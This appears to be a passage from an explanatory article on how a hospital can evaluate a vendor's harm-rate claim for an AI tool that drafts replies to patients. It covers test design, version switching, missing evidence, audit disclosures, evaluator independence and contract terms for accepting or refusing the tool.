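Better tests can remove some of this doubt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to test under conditions close to real use and to keep the test questions private. It also advises those who use software to grade the answers to compare its grades with human judgments on a representative sample. The hospital should check its human graders too, for example by mixing in a few dozen deliberately harmful drafts, and should define "harmful" before seeing any drafts. If the tool fails and the vendor repairs it, the hospital should retest it with new messages and report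 both results.

### If the hospital gets a different version

All of these figures depend on the hospital receiving the version it tested. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it won't, and that the tests provide no evidence about the other version. The probability is then 0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 58%, or 87%. Even an unlimited number of clean tests couldn't raise it above 92%, so the hospital would do better to check which version it will receive than to keep testing.

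The problem is worse if vendors with false claims are the ones that switch versions. If one in five of them supplied a special version that never produced a harmful draft, a false claim would pass the test 24% of the time instead of 5%, and the probability that a passing claim is true would fall to 77%.

The hospital can guard against a switch by writing the version number into the contract and repeating a few hundred of its tests on the live system after installation.

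### The certificate and the missing training data

The certificate hardly changes the probability, because a vendor can have orderly procedures and still sell a tool with a rate of 0.3%. If 60% of vendors with true claims and 50% of those with false claims held a certificate, having one would multiply the odds by 1.2 and raise the probability from 94% to 95%. Even that increase may be too large, because if the certification body relied on the vendor's own test report, the hospital would be counting the vendor's claims twice.

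The hospital can estimate the overall rate of harmful drafts by measuring the drafts directly, without the training data. But without that data, it can't tell whether the vendor had permission to use other hospitals' messages, or whether the tool might reveal information about the patients who wrote them.

The training data might also have shown that the tool had seen few messages in Spanish. If 5% of the hospital's patients write in Spanish, a random sample of 1,000 messages includes about 50 of theirs. Even if the drafts for all 50 are clean, that result is consistent with an error rate as high as 6%. The hospital can reduce this uncertainty without the vendor's help by testing more Spanish messages.

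The vendor's refusal to disclose its training data is weak evidence about the tool's harm rate, because such secrecy is common. A refusal to say how many harmful drafts customers had reported would be more informative. If vendors with false claims were twice as likely to refuse, that refusal would halve the odds that the claim is true, lowering the probability from 94% to 89%. The hospital should ask how much more often a bad vendor would refuse than a good one. This differs from the unraveling argument, under which the hospital would assume the worst from either refusal.

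### What to do with the gaps

A hospital that compares several vendors on a scorecard needs a rule for missing evidence, and vendors will adapt to whichever rule it chooses. For example, a vendor that would score 90 for accuracy, 80 for security and 40 for its handling of Spanish, an average of 70, can withhold the evidence on Spanish.

| Rule for a missing result | Vendor's score if it hides the 40 | What the rule encourages |
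|---|---|---|
| Score it as a failure, at 0 | 57 | Disclosing even poor results |
| Leave it blank and average the rest | 85 | Hiding anything below the vendor's own average |
| Assume the market average, here 60 | 77 | Hiding anything below the market average |

If a hospital assumes that vendors who don't disclose their results are average, that assumption can become steadily less accurate. When the hospital calculates the average only from vendors that disclose, the average rises as weak vendors stop disclosing, which gives the next weakest a reason to stop too. Eventually every vendor except the best has a reason to hide its result.

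Scoring gaps as failures gives vendors the best incentive to disclose, but it can penalise a vendor that is protecting patients' records or was never asked for the information. It also rewards vendors for submitting any document that fills the gap. Applied to published test results of general models, the rule would fail nearly everyone. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, the developers had provided none of these settings and the outsiders 16.6%.

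Reuel and colleagues therefore accept incomplete records and show readers where the gaps are. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains that EveryEvalEver, a shared database that supplies some of their data, also accepts blanks so that it doesn't lose useful results. This works well for a database, but a scorecard must show the blanks beside the total, or the vendor benefits from them, as in the table.

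Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and cite two financial auditing standards as precedents. Those standards call for a milder response. An accountant who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion, or gives none if the missing evidence could affect the accounts as a whole, but doesn't declare the accounts false.

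The hospital can choose a rule for each gap. It should treat a missing version number as a failure, because the vendor can supply one very easily and the hospital can't rely on its tests without it. It should leave the entry for training data blank and list the questions that remain unanswered as a result. Filling a gap with an average is reasonable only if the vendor had no influence over the gap, for instance if the hospital's computer lost a file.

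### What the report has to state

Readers of the hospital's report also need to know how the hospital got its evidence. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a standard set of disclosures for AI audits. An audit card covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. The auditors also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

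Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading models, published from 2023 to 2025, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information). The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had examined, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on how the evaluators were selected and paid. Only three reports included any information about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and none described what would make its findings obsolete. The scores measure how much a report discloses, so a report could get the top score for review by explaining why nobody had reviewed the work. Evaluators were under little official pressure to disclose more, since only 2 of the 21 laws, standards and company policies in the study called for a description of the evaluators' access.

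An audit card for the hospital could be short.

| Subject | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 4.2, with the settings planned for this hospital |
| Access received | Unlimited queries for three weeks, the certificate and its scope, and a count of harmful drafts reported by customers |
| Access refused | Training data; the vendor cited trade secrets |
| Choice of tests | The hospital drew 1,000 messages at random from the past year and defined "harmful" before testing |
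| People and payment | Two nurses and a doctor with no ties to the vendor, which waived its usage fees |
| Redactions | The vendor removed one supplier's name, which doesn't affect the conclusion |
| Expiry | June 30, 2027, or earlier if the vendor changes the model or its instructions, or if the hospital uses the tool for new kinds of message |

The entry on redactions follows METR's practice of telling readers whether anything important is missing. For the expiry, Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions no longer holds. They acknowledge that nobody agrees yet on how large a change to an AI system has to be to end a finding's validity. The hospital should therefore name the relevant changes in advance.

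A standard called AEF-1 also covers the terms of such work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published it in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Brundage and colleagues write that under the standard, evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and their payment must not depend on the results. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the Forum's open letter about evaluators who work inside leading AI companies, adds that they should keep full editorial control and disclose their access and the terms of the evaluation.

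Critics consider these rules too weak. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1 overlooks recent employment and pending job offers, lets evaluators' donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman also argues that many of the forum's twelve members have close ties to the industry and to the same charitable funders. METR's admission that hopes of future access affected its drafting supports the point about leverage. Evaluators can disclose such hopes in their reports, even though no rule can eliminate them. The hospital should likewise report whether any of its reviewers has consulted for the vendor and whether it owns shares in the vendor.

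### One finding in three versions

An overstated version of the hospital's finding might be:

> Independent testing and international certification confirm that the tool is safe and that fewer than 1 reply in 1,000 is harmful.

The tests don't confirm this, because they are consistent with rates up to 3 in 1,000. The certification body didn't test any replies, and "safe" also covers privacy and other matters the hospital didn't examine.

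A cautious committee might prefer an evasive version:

> Our review identified no significant concerns. However, all AI tools carry risks, results may vary, and users should exercise appropriate care.

Nothing the tool did could prove this wrong. Readers can't tell whether the hospital tested ten drafts or ten thousand, or what "significant" means.

An exact version takes more words:

> We tested version 4.2 on 1,000 randomly chosen messages from our patients and found no harmful drafts. If our reviewers recognised every harmful draft, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. This supports the vendor's claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 but doesn't establish it. Only about 50 of the messages were in Spanish, too few to draw a useful conclusion about them. The vendor declined to show its training data, so we don't know whether it had permission to use the data.

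The exact version leaves out the 94% because that figure depends on the hospital's assumptions. Another hospital can start from different odds and apply the same test result. The first hospital can still put the 94% in an internal memo, along with the table of alternatives.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends describing the purpose of an evaluation and the context of use it represents. Evaluators should withhold only sensitive details. For this hospital, those would be the patients' messages and most of the test set, which it may want to reuse.

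### Accept, accept with conditions, or refuse

Even if the vendor's claim is true, the tool may not be worth buying. It would produce 100 harmful drafts a year at a rate of 0.05%, and 600 at 0.3%. Suppose that nurses catch nine in ten, that each one they miss costs $10,000 on average, including the harm to the patient, and that the tool otherwise saves the hospital $300,000 a year. The hospital then gains $200,000 a year at the lower rate and loses $300,000 at the higher one. On these figures, it should accept the tool if the probability of the lower rate is above 60%. It would therefore accept the tool at a probability of 94%, but the sceptic, who puts the probability at 36%, would not.

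A trial period can make the tool acceptable even to the sceptic. In three months the tool would write 50,000 drafts, and nurses who catch nine in ten harmful ones would record about 22 at the lower rate or 135 at the higher. The hospital could easily tell these apart and cancel the contract if the rate was the higher one, losing $75,000 instead of $300,000. It would then need only a 27% probability of the lower rate to accept. But at the higher rate, about 15 harmful replies would still reach patients during the trial. The hospital could reduce that number by having a second nurse check each draft.

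For the trial to work, the system must keep each draft and the nurse's final reply, and nurses must record which corrections prevented harm. If they approve drafts without reading them, the log will make the tool look better than it is.

The hospital can also ask for a warranty, a contractual promise that fewer than 1 draft in 1,000 will be harmful, with a refund or compensation if the log shows otherwise. If 90% of vendors with true claims and 30% of those with false claims would sign it, a signature raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 75%, compared with 58% for the bare statement. A signature is much weaker evidence if the vendor has never measured the rate or couldn't afford to pay.

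Other conditions can make up for specific gaps. The vendor can promise to cover any claims over its training data, which protects the hospital's budget but not the people whose data the vendor used. The hospital can limit the tool to messages in English until it has tested the tool enough in Spanish. It can also require enough notice before any change of model to repeat its tests.

All of this requires a contract that permits testing. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product. The vendor removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations, so it may have been only standard wording that nobody had questioned. US federal agencies must test AI in realistic conditions before using it for high-impact purposes and then monitor it for changes, and their contracts must not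 prevent them from doing so. Private hospitals aren't bound by these rules but can adopt them.

The hospital should refuse the tool if the vendor forbids testing or logging, or won't commit to a version. If the hospital can't test the tool, log its use, or rely on a fixed version, it might never discover that the claim was false, so a trial would no longer limit its losses. It should also refuse if nurses don't have time to read the drafts, however good the vendor's evidence is. When it refuses, it can tell the vendor which evidence or terms would change its decision.
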